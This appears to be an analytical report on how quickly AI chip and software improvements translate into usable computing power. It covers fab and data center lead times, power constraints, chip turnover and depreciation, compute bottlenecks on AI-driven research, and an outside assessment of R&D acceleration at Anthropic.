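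Elon Musk's Terafab project in Texas is a more ambitious attempt to add capacity. When investors asked about it in April, Wei said there were "no shortcuts". By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any shared fab, and the company has sent a team to look at Texas for its own expansion. The talks suggest that a new owner with plenty of money may still need an established foundry's experience, though they don't yet show that Terafab can build faster.

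### Buildings and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years (its November 2026 figure is 2.1 years). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to measure the time from the first visible land clearing or construction until the site's power capacity reaches a gigawatt. Its researchers usually assume that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but choose a later date if the cooling or power equipment is not ready. They estimate power partly from the cooling equipment they can see, a method that can be off by a factor of two in either direction. The resulting construction times are precise enough to distinguish two years from five, but not 24 months from 26.

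Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave build times of 1 to 3.6 years for individual sites. The 1-year figure was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site rather than the time a completed project took.

This construction time need not delay a new chip, because a company can start the building while engineers are still designing the chip. Starting early is riskier if the new chip needs different racks or cooling, as Nvidia's customers found with Blackwell.

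Getting electricity to a data center can take longer than constructing the building. Many developers choose natural gas because gas plants are fairly quick to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Companies that ordered turbines early can still build quickly, but later buyers have to wait or find another source of power. According to the same article, a typical solar, wind or battery project takes about five years, and a transmission line takes about a decade. It also reports that AEP Ohio, an electric utility, paused new data center connections.

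It is less clear how many finished chips are sitting idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast in late 2025 that he was short of powered buildings, not chips, and had chips he could not plug in. But TSMC's managers said in January that the big cloud companies had planned their power five or six years earlier. By October TSMC was sending its own staff to check construction and power at American data centers, and Wei said the cloud companies were well prepared.

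TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors that its customers can use every chip it makes, but it has also committed tens of billions of dollars on that assumption. Nadella was describing one company at one time. Both accounts could be true if chips are scarce worldwide but some sit unused at particular sites that lack power. Neither account includes the number of chips in storage.

### When performance per watt helps

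A chip that does more work per watt raises total computing power only where electricity is the limit. In simplified form,

computing power in use = the smaller of: chips × computing power per chip; electricity × computing power per watt

TSMC's A14 process lets designers make a chip 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or keep the old speed and use 25% to 30% less power. When chips are scarce, the faster version adds 10% to 15% to total compute, while the lower-power version only lowers the electricity bill. When power is scarce and chips are plentiful, the lower-power version is much better, because the same electricity can run 33% to 43% more processors. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, since memory, networking and cooling also use power.

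An operator with a full data center can also replace old chips with more efficient ones. Jalapeño did much more work per watt than Blackwell in OpenAI's tests, so switching could add a lot of computing power for some tasks without a new power connection. But this would remove chips that still work. If new chips are scarce, the operator would do better to put them in another building with spare power and keep the old ones running.

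Efficiency has already let data centers' computing capacity grow faster than their power supplies. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024 (about 3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for power has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold). These rates suggest that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has improved by roughly 40% a year. More electricity has accounted for most of the growth, so better chips have reduced the need for new power plants but are far from removing it.

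## How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Once better chips reach data centers, their effect on total computing power depends on how quickly their share of installed chips rises. That share rises when owners retire old chips and when companies buy more new ones than they need as replacements. In a cotton mill with a fixed number of looms, only retirement matters. If each loom lasts 20 years, new looms make up about 5% of the total after one year and half after ten. By contrast, the stock of AI chips is growing so fast that most of it would be new even if nobody retired an old chip.

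### The share of recent chips

Suppose the installed base, measured in H100-equivalents, grows by a factor g every year and nobody retires anything. A year ago the base was 1/g of its present size, and T years ago it was g^(−T) of its present size. Those older chips are all still running, so everything else must be newer:

share delivered in the last T years = 1 − g^(−T)

If the base grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips that were there a year ago make up 40% of today's total, and the chips added since make up 60%. After two years, the original chips are down to 16% and the newer ones make up 84%. New chips overtake old ones after exactly one doubling time, which is nine months at this growth rate. (This is a comparison of computing power. A count of physical chips would turn over more slowly, because a new chip usually does the work of several old ones.)

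Suppose owners also retire a fraction d of the old chips each year, but buy enough new ones for the total to keep growing by g. The formula then becomes

share delivered in the last T years = 1 − ((1 − d) ÷ g)^T

The table compares growth rates with and without retirement.

| Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Share under one year old, no retirement | Share under two years old, no retirement | Share under one year old, 20% retired each year |
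|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 months | 67% | 89% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 60% | 84% | 68% |
| 2.0 | 12 months | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 21 months | 33% | 56% | 47% |
| 1.2 | 46 months | 17% | 31% | 33% |
| 1.0 | never | 0% | 0% | 20% |

If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year, retiring a fifth of the old chips that year raises the share of new ones by only eight percentage points. At 20% growth, the same retirement rate doubles the share. If the stock isn't growing, every new chip has to replace an old one.

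### What a better chip adds to the total

Suppose that at time zero AI finishes a design m times as good as the one companies would otherwise have used. After a lead time of L years, every chip delivered has the new design. Count the stock at time zero as 1. Without the new design, the stock at time t would be g^t. Of this, g^L was already in service when the better chips began to arrive, so it is unchanged. The rest, g^t − g^L, becomes m times as powerful:

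total with the new design = g^L + m × (g^t − g^L)

Dividing by g^t gives the factor by which the design has raised total computing power:

m − (m − 1) × g^(−(t − L))

This equals 1 + (m − 1) × the share of the stock delivered since the better chips began to arrive. For a design twice as good, it is 1 plus that share.

With m = 2 and a lead time of one year, the design adds nothing in the first year. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, total computing power at the end of the second year is 1.6 times what it would have been without the design, and at the end of the third year 1.84 times. If the stock grows by only 20% a year, the factors are 1.17 and 1.31. The factor approaches 2 in both cases, but it reaches 1.9 after three and a half years with the fast-growing stock and after more than thirteen years with the slow-growing one.

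The gain also saves less time when the stock grows fast. In the fast-growing stock, ordinary growth would take about six months to match the factor of 1.6 gained at year two. In the slow-growing stock, it would take about ten months to match the factor of 1.17.

The formula generously assumes that every chip company adopts the design on the same day. In practice, one company usually gets it first. Google shipped about 22% of the world's new AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025. If Google alone used the design and kept that share, the factor at year two would be about 1.13 instead of 1.6.

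Production also takes time to switch over. If the new design's share of deliveries rises steadily from zero to 100% over the year after the first chips arrive, the factor at year two falls from 1.6 to about 1.35, and the factor at year three from 1.84 to about 1.74. A steady ramp lowers the factor about as much as an extra delay of half the ramp's length.

Retiring old chips raises the factor. If owners retire 20% of old chips each year and the total still grows 2.5-fold, the factor at year two is 1.68. But to keep up that growth, factories have to make extra chips to replace the retired ones. If factory output is fixed, retiring a working chip increases the new chips' share of the total only by making the total smaller.

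The formula also holds only if the better chip doesn't reduce the number of chips made. A chip twice as good doesn't increase total compute if it needs twice as much of a scarce input, such as memory.

### What companies have bought

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). It grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on sales since 2022, was 3.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). The 2.5-fold estimate is a better guide to current growth because it excludes the 2023 surge.

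Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recorded its first Rubin sales only in the quarter that ended in October 2026, which is consistent with a lull.

These are growth rates for sales, but the turnover formulas use the growth rate of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while companies installed 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024. If the stock at the start of 2025 is counted as one unit, companies added two units that year. If they added 2.5 times as much in 2026, the stock would grow from three units to eight, or 2.7-fold. Another 2.5-fold rise in additions the next year would bring it to 20.5, or 2.6-fold growth. The stock's growth rate thus approaches that of sales, and 2.5 is a reasonable value of g as long as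 the sales trend continues. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so the 2026 growth in this example would bring the total to roughly 53 million by the end of that year.

Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates from January 2026 add up to 5.0 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of September 2024 and 16.5 million a year later. By then, 70% of the total was less than a year old, and 94% was less than two years old. With g = 3.3, the growth over that year, the formula gives 70% and 91%. The one-year figures match automatically because both come from the same growth, so only the two-year figure is a fair test. The formula's 91% is slightly low because the stock had grown even faster the year before. The 94% is also a little too high because the data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024.

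The same estimates give the mix of chips at the end of September 2025.

| Chips | Share of all AI computing power sold since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 35% |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200 and versions for China) | 28% |
| Google TPUs | 17% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 9% |
| AMD Instinct | 6% |
| Huawei Ascend | 3% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 2% |

Blackwell overtook Hopper in total computing power between July and September 2025, less than a year after its first commercial shipments, even though there were still more than twice as many Hopper chips. The older A100's share of the total had shrunk to almost nothing, but companies had bought about a million A100s and A800s since the start of 2022, and many were probably still running.

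Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought 1.9 million of Nvidia's GB200 processors and 1.5 million of its GB300s, the two main Blackwell models. Each counts as about 2.5 H100s, so together they made up about 8.6 million H100-equivalents, or 43% of all the AI computing power sold. If every AI chip sold from October 2024 onward had been a Blackwell, the share would have been about 75%. It was lower because other companies also sold chips and Nvidia kept selling its Hopper chips. Even though Nvidia was the largest supplier and the total stock was tripling annually, its new generation took more than a year to approach half of that stock.

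Blackwell also took over new purchases gradually. By Epoch AI's figures, it accounted for 20% of the world's spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, 47% in the next quarter, then 60%, 72% and 79%. The formula is therefore more realistic if it assumes a one-year ramp rather than a sudden switch. An update within a generation can spread faster. Nvidia began selling the GB300 in volume in the second quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published the following January, reports that the GB300 by then made up most of the computing power Nvidia was selling.

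### Better chips and bigger budgets

Part of the growth that speeds up turnover comes from better chips. Epoch AI measured this improvement by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Dividing the 2.5-fold growth in sales by 1.49 gives about 1.7, so spending must have grown by roughly 70% a year. This is approximate because the two trends cover slightly different periods and Epoch AI measured performance differently in each. The estimate suggests that if spending stopped growing but chips kept improving at the same rate, sales of computing power would still grow by 49% a year, and eventually about a third of the stock would be less than a year old, compared with 60% now. If chips also stopped improving, sales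 would be flat and the stock would grow more and more slowly, so retirement would become the main source of turnover.

Growth has varied widely around the 49% average. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as spending shifted to Blackwell. The chips companies bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those they bought in 2024. A new design raises average performance per dollar only when buyers switch to it, so the average can stay flat while engineers make a lot of progress on the next chip.

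Companies also do not all buy the chip with the best performance for its price. Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the average purchase at the end of 2025. Much of this gap exists because Google gets its TPUs at close to the cost of production, with a margin for Broadcom, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's much larger margin. The gap would have been smaller if Google had sold TPUs to everyone at market prices.

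Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's total. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% more powerful, as newer models replaced older ones, but most of the increase in computing power came from making more chips.

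### Peak speed and useful work

For some jobs, new chips take over faster than the H100-equivalent figures indicate. Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks such as writing and testing a program, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

The difference arises because agentic inference depends heavily on moving data, which the H100-equivalent leaves out. To produce each new piece of text, a chip must read the model's weights and its record of the task so far from memory. A large model also needs several chips, which must exchange data quickly. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

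If both growth figures describe the installed base, then for every unit at the start of the year, companies added 1.6 units of peak computing power and 3.6 units of inference capacity for agentic work. Per unit of peak computing power, the added chips would therefore have 2.25 times the inference capacity of the old ones. They would make up 62% of the total by peak computing power and 78% by inference capacity.

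A new generation therefore doesn't have a single value of m. If a chip moves data twice as fast as its predecessor but has the same peak arithmetic speed, m might be close to 2 for agentic inference but would be 1 in H100-equivalents. Training depends more on arithmetic than text generation does, so the peak figure is probably more accurate for training.

The H100-equivalent still has an advantage for forecasting total computing power because forecasters can calculate it from a chip's specifications alone. A measure of useful work depends on which models people run, which change every few months.

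### How long a chip lasts

People who argue about how long AI chips last often mean different things. A chip's physical life ends when it fails and nobody repairs it. Its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run, or when another chip would make more valuable use of its space in the data center. Its accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads its cost. Its life at the frontier ends when developers stop using it to train the largest models. An eight-year-old chip could still work and earn money after its cost has been fully written off, yet be useless for training a leading model.

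Epoch AI expects AI chips to last several years physically and thinks many of those sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, but notes that the exact figures are controversial. How long chips last has little effect on the size of the stock. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the total even if all of them still work.

Researchers can measure more precisely how long a chip is used to train the largest models, because developers sometimes publish which chips they used. For each chip design, Epoch AI looked for the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest by training computation when the model came out. The median time from the chip's release to the model's publication was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.

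This median comes from only five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but Epoch AI set them aside because researchers trained only about two frontier models on each, versus more than nine on each newer one. It also left out any chip that developers had used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since that chip's run might not be over. Seven months is longer than 95% of past gaps between frontier models trained on the same chip. Leaving out chips still in use may make the typical life look shorter than it is, but companies often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes the measured life slightly too long.

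The 3.9 years start when the design is released, so a company that buys the chip two years later could expect about two years of frontier training from it. Nvidia was shipping the H100 by October 2022, so if the H100 matched the median, the last frontier model trained on it would have appeared around September 2026. By then companies had bought millions of H100s, most of them in 2024 or later, so many of these chips would have spent less than half of a six-year accounting life at the frontier.

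After that, owners can use the old chips for inference, for training smaller models, or for research experiments. Chips used in these ways still count toward the world's computing power, but a developer that needs tens of thousands of the newest chips working together gets less help from them than their H100-equivalent total suggests.

### The depreciation dispute

The main public argument about chip lifetimes concerns company accounts. A company that buys $12 billion worth of servers records the cost gradually, as depreciation. It would record $4 billion a year over three years, or $2 billion a year over six. The company spends the same cash on either schedule, but the longer one makes its profits $2 billion higher in each of the first three years and $2 billion lower in each of the next three.

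In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued on X that the big cloud companies were inflating their profits by depreciating hardware with a product cycle of two to three years over a much longer period. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

The companies also disagree with each other about the right depreciation period. In 2025 Meta lengthened its schedule for most servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its schedule for some from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Nvidia responded to Burry in a memo to analysts, arguing that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they use them that long, and that old A100s remain busy. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, told CNBC the same month that its A100s were fully booked. It had also rented out a batch of H100s again at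 95% of the original price after a contract ended.

Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar trend is one way to judge between them. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the cost of matching an old chip's performance with new hardware falls by about a third each year. The table compares that cost with the old chip's remaining value in the accounts under two depreciation schedules, assuming it has no resale value at the end.

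| Age of chip | Cost of equal performance from new chips | Value on a three-year schedule | Value on a six-year schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| 2 years | 45% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 years | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 years | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| 5 years | 14% | 0% | 17% |
| 6 years | 9% | 0% | 0% |

By this measure, Burry is right that a six-year schedule overstates the chips' value, especially in the second and third years. But a three-year schedule would write off a chip completely while it still had nearly a third of its value. A better chip goes on sale every two or three years, but people can keep using the old one for years afterward.

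Actual prices have fallen more slowly than the trend implies. Epoch AI puts the price of a new H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of only 13% in two years, even though Blackwell had arrived by then. CoreWeave's experience also suggests a slower decline, but the company has borrowed heavily to buy chips and has a strong interest in their value. Even if every A100 were fully booked, rents could fall so far that the chips never earned back what their owners paid for them.

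So far, evidence on demand in 2026 favors the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that a shortage of computing power was probably near if those trends continued, and they expected it to raise the price of the most capable models. They thought the shortage would be worst for the long agentic tasks that suit new chips best. They expected everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper models, which old chips can probably still run well. Such a shortage would support rents for old hardware, but it would not determine what that hardware will be worth in 2029, and the six-year schedules depend on prices that far ahead.

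How long chips stay in use has little direct effect on the world's total computing power when the stock is growing quickly. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, retiring every chip at three years old instead of six would reduce it by only about 6%. At 20% growth, the same change would reduce it by 37%. The indirect effect could be greater. If short-lived hardware proved unprofitable, companies would probably cut spending, and the stock would grow more slowly. New designs would then take longer to spread, even if owners retired old chips sooner.

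### When owners keep old chips

Electricity costs alone give an owner little reason to switch off an old chip. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, to cover servers, networking and cooling. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one H100 costs about 11 cents an hour. If the chip rents for even $1 an hour, it earns about nine times that. Staff and repairs add to the running cost, but the purchase price is already spent and should not affect the decision.

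So while chips are scarce, an owner with spare power does best to keep the old ones running beside the new.

A shortage of power changes this, because an old chip uses electricity that a better one could use. A data center with 100 megawatts of power can run about 71,000 H100s, or 36,000 GB300s with a combined peak of about 90,000 H100-equivalents. If it is already full of H100s, replacing them all would raise its peak computing power by only 26%, and the GB300s alone would cost about $1.5 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price of $43,000 each. If the owner could find another 100 megawatts elsewhere and keep the H100s running, the same GB300s would add 90,000 H100-equivalents instead of 19,000.

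The case for replacement can be much stronger for agentic inference. NVIDIA reports that, on a test that replays long coding sessions, its GB300 racks produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as its H200 servers, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. With a larger model, they produced up to 80 times as much. These are best cases from a company that sells the replacement, and the ratio depends heavily on the model and on how fast each user needs an answer. But even a fivefold advantage would let the owner of the 100-megawatt site do work that would otherwise need another 400 megawatts of H200s. If new power connections took years, replacing chips that still worked could easily be worthwhile.

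Retiring only the oldest chips would free little power. The roughly one million A100s and A800s sold since the start of 2022 are rated at about 0.4 gigawatts in total, compared with more than 10 gigawatts for all the chips in Epoch AI's database in early 2026. If owners had replaced them all with GB300s using the same power, total compute at the end of September 2025 would have been about 2.5% higher. Hopper chips use far more power in total, so early retirement would make a noticeable difference only if owners began retiring them too.

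The owner of a crowded site can make room for new chips by selling its H100s to a company with spare power, or by moving them to an older building that could not cool Blackwell racks. The old chips then stay in use alongside the new ones. If every site ran short of power, owners could install new chips only by switching off old ones, and a better design would spread only as fast as they were willing to replace working hardware.

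## Which AI-driven gains arrive first

Suppose an AI system became equally good, on the same day, at improving training methods, designing chips and planning chip factories. Its training methods could be in use within months, its chips in a year or two, and its factories several years later. Forethought expects AI-driven gains to arrive in that order, with software first, then chip technology, then chip production. The argument has four premises:

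1. Software gains have the shortest delay between a finished improvement and its use.
2. Software research is the easiest of the three kinds of work to automate, and physical production is the hardest.
3. Developers who want fast progress will put their effort where the returns come soonest.
4. Later gains add to earlier ones instead of replacing them.

Either of the first two premises alone would put software gains first. Even if AI automated chip research on the same day as software research, the software gains would reach users sooner. Under the fourth premise, developers would keep improving their algorithms while better chips arrived, so each stage would include the gains of the one before.

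### How long each gain takes

In March 2025 Forethought estimated the main delay for software improvements at about three months, the time needed to train a new leading model. Introducing new chip technology in factories and producing a stock of chips with it would take many months, and building new fabs would take years.

The three-month figure covers only the training run. A better method for pretraining (the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data) also can't be used until the next run starts. If a developer did three-month runs back to back and finished a new method at a random time, the next run would start six weeks later on average and end three months after that. Developers seldom publish the length of their runs, so it is hard to know whether the three-month figure has changed.

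Some hardware delays have shortened while others have grown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that CoreWeave took about three months to install delivered hardware in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025. OpenAI's Jalapeño suggests that chip design can be faster too. But customers now wait longer for production capacity, which could easily cancel out a two-month saving, and new fabs still take years to build.

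The table gives the wait from the moment an improvement is finished. It leaves out queues.

| Gain | What must happen before anyone can use it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts or scaffolding (the program that gives a model tools and divides up its work) | Engineers test the change and update the software | Days |
| A faster kernel or scheduling rule | Engineers check it and install it on compatible machines | Days to weeks |
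| Better fine-tuning | The developer prepares data and briefly retrains an existing model | Days to weeks |
| A better pretraining method | The developer completes a new training run | About three months, plus the wait for the run to start |
| A better chip design for an existing production line | Factories make the chip and data centers install it | 8 to 19 months from tape-out to delivery, then weeks to three months |
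| A training method that needs the new chip | Companies install enough of the chips, and a developer completes a run on them | The chip's wait plus about three months |
| A major process upgrade in an existing fab | The foundry refits the fab, and customers adapt their designs | About two years, plus production |
| More fabs of the current kind | Builders finish the fab, and engineers install the machines and ramp up output | Three to five years |
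| A new type of lithography machine | Its maker builds it, and foundries adapt their processes to it | Over six years from first shipment to use at TSMC, for High-NA EUV |
| Fabs built by robots | Engineers develop the robots, factories mass-produce them, and the robots build and equip the fabs | Unknown |

Some software gains therefore take longer than some chip gains. Forethought accepts this, but expects the slowest parts of software and chip research to contribute only a little to each field's progress.

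### How easily AI can do the work

AI developers are well placed to automate software research because they can watch their own engineers at work, generate their own training data, and score many results automatically. Chip research is harder to automate, as Forethought explains, because most of the experts work at other companies and pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice. Their tasks are also more varied, and many of their experiments have to be done physically. Running a supply chain from mine to fab would also require capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

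These reasons apply better to manufacturing research than to chip design. Google has employed both AI researchers and chip designers for years, and OpenAI now has its own chip team. OpenAI's agents can test a layout change overnight without using a wafer. An engineer working on a new transistor at TSMC still has to make and measure test wafers, and TSMC has little reason to hand the results to an AI developer. AI may therefore automate much of chip design well before it automates manufacturing research, although Forethought puts both under chip technology.

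The third premise is less convincing, because effort may not follow the order closely even if the gains do. Forethought predicts that a developer in a hurry would use up the quickest software gains, then turn to chip designs that existing factories can make, and also look for ways to shorten the delays. But OpenAI began hiring its chip team in the middle of 2024, when software was improving quickly. A long delay is a reason to start early, because a company that waited for software gains to run out would then have to wait another two years for its first chips. Companies also hire different people for software and chip design. The premise is more convincing for AI agents, since the same chips can run agents on either job and a developer short of computing power has to choose.

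### Whether software research has to wait for chips

Software research itself uses a lot of computing power, because researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work. A million AI researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. They would finish fewer improvements until more chips arrived, but the ones they finished would run on existing hardware.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several shortages that could have this effect. A developer may run short of chips for experiments, for running the AI researchers, or for training the final model, and of people for tasks that AI can't do. Customers compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about equally between R&D and serving its products.

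How much a chip shortage slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes. For example, researchers could choose experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without chips eventually stops helping. If σ is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with drivers and taxis.

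Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should buy more of it per employee, and the size of the response reveals σ:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Using raw computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers, at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead. Computing had become much cheaper, but models had grown so fast that each of these experiments had become more expensive, even relative to wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10, a value that is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable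 from zero.

The two results contradict each other, and the data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the research compute figures are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments. The assumption also distorts the second regression, which includes training compute as an explanatory variable. Because they calculated research compute from training compute, the same quantity is on both sides and largely cancels out, so the estimate of σ reflects little except changes in headcount. The result near zero is therefore weak evidence that chips are a hard limit.

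Tom Davidson had already answered an earlier form of the objection, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had borrowed a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing. If labor and computing power have equal weight and σ is below 1, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers working with today's chips could speed up software progress only by a factor of

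2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

This limit is about 5 when σ is 0.7 and about 30 when σ is 0.83. When σ is zero, the limit is 1, which means no speed-up.

Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and has doubts about one below 30. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failures early and optimize every layer of the code, which workers in a washing machine factory can't do. Manufacturing studies also cover worker-to-machine ratios that vary by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability.

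Davidson's argument from history applies most directly to the second estimate by Whitfill and Wu. Over the previous ten years, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the frontier. If the number of those experiments strictly limited algorithmic progress, that progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good reason to reject a σ of zero, but it doesn't show how far above zero σ is. Davidson bases his own range, roughly 0.83 to 1, mostly on judgment and conversations with AI researchers.

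Most of the disagreement makes little difference for the speed-ups now under discussion. The table shows how much faster software would improve with more research labor, based on the same model with equal weights and a fixed number of chips.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |

Unless σ is close to zero, a tenfold increase in labor makes progress two to three times as fast. Estimates for different values of σ diverge only after a much larger increase in labor, when more or better chips would become much more valuable. Davidson concludes that computing power probably won't hold back AI-driven software research until its late stages. Even so, he gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

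### AI-assisted chips already on the way

AI has been contributing to chips for years, including Nvidia's H100 and several TPU generations, and OpenAI's Jalapeño is on its way. So although software gains arrive first, chip gains won't start from nothing when software gains slow down. Chips that reach data centers in 2027 will include work that AI systems did in 2025 and 2026, and they will arrive on schedule whatever happens to software in the meantime.

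New software and new AI-assisted chips therefore arrive at the same time, but the chips were designed with older AI. Suppose AI could improve a chip design by 2% in 2024, 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, and that chips took two years to reach customers. In 2026, customers would receive chips with the 2% improvement, while designers would already have tools capable of 8%. This gap would be wider if AI improved faster.

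The gains now on their way also seem modest, judging by the published figures for AlphaChip and Jalapeño. There is no public evidence that the chips arriving in the next year owe most of their improvement to AI.

### Taking a larger share of existing chips

A developer that needs more computing power can sometimes rent chips that someone else is using instead of waiting for factories to make more. Epoch AI estimated in May that the five best-supplied frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its September estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents, were 1.74 for OpenAI, 1.58 for Google DeepMind, 1.19 for Anthropic, 1.00 for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 for SpaceX's xAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because their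 parent companies also use chips for other work, such as recommending videos and renting out cloud servers. Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

AI companies can add computing power quickly by renting chips that already exist. This year Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on computing in all of 2025. Epoch AI also attributes much of this year's rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices to Anthropic and OpenAI.

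When chips change hands, the world's total stays the same, so one developer gains chips only if another loses them. Moving chips from a data center used to recommend advertisements to one used to train frontier models can still speed up AI research. Forethought points out that this kind of growth is limited because nobody can use more than 100% of the chips.

That limit may not be far off. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025. If the world's total tripled each year, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, closer to the recent growth in chip sales, they would be using all of it in about three and a half years. In practice they would have to slow much earlier, because other owners have profitable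 uses for their chips. From then on, frontier developers' computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production.

Much of the recent growth at these companies has come from new hardware. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips made up most of the total by the end of the year. Renting old chips can cover a shortage for a few years, but companies still need better ones.

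### What happened at Anthropic

Progress at Anthropic offers a partial test of this order. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

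Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

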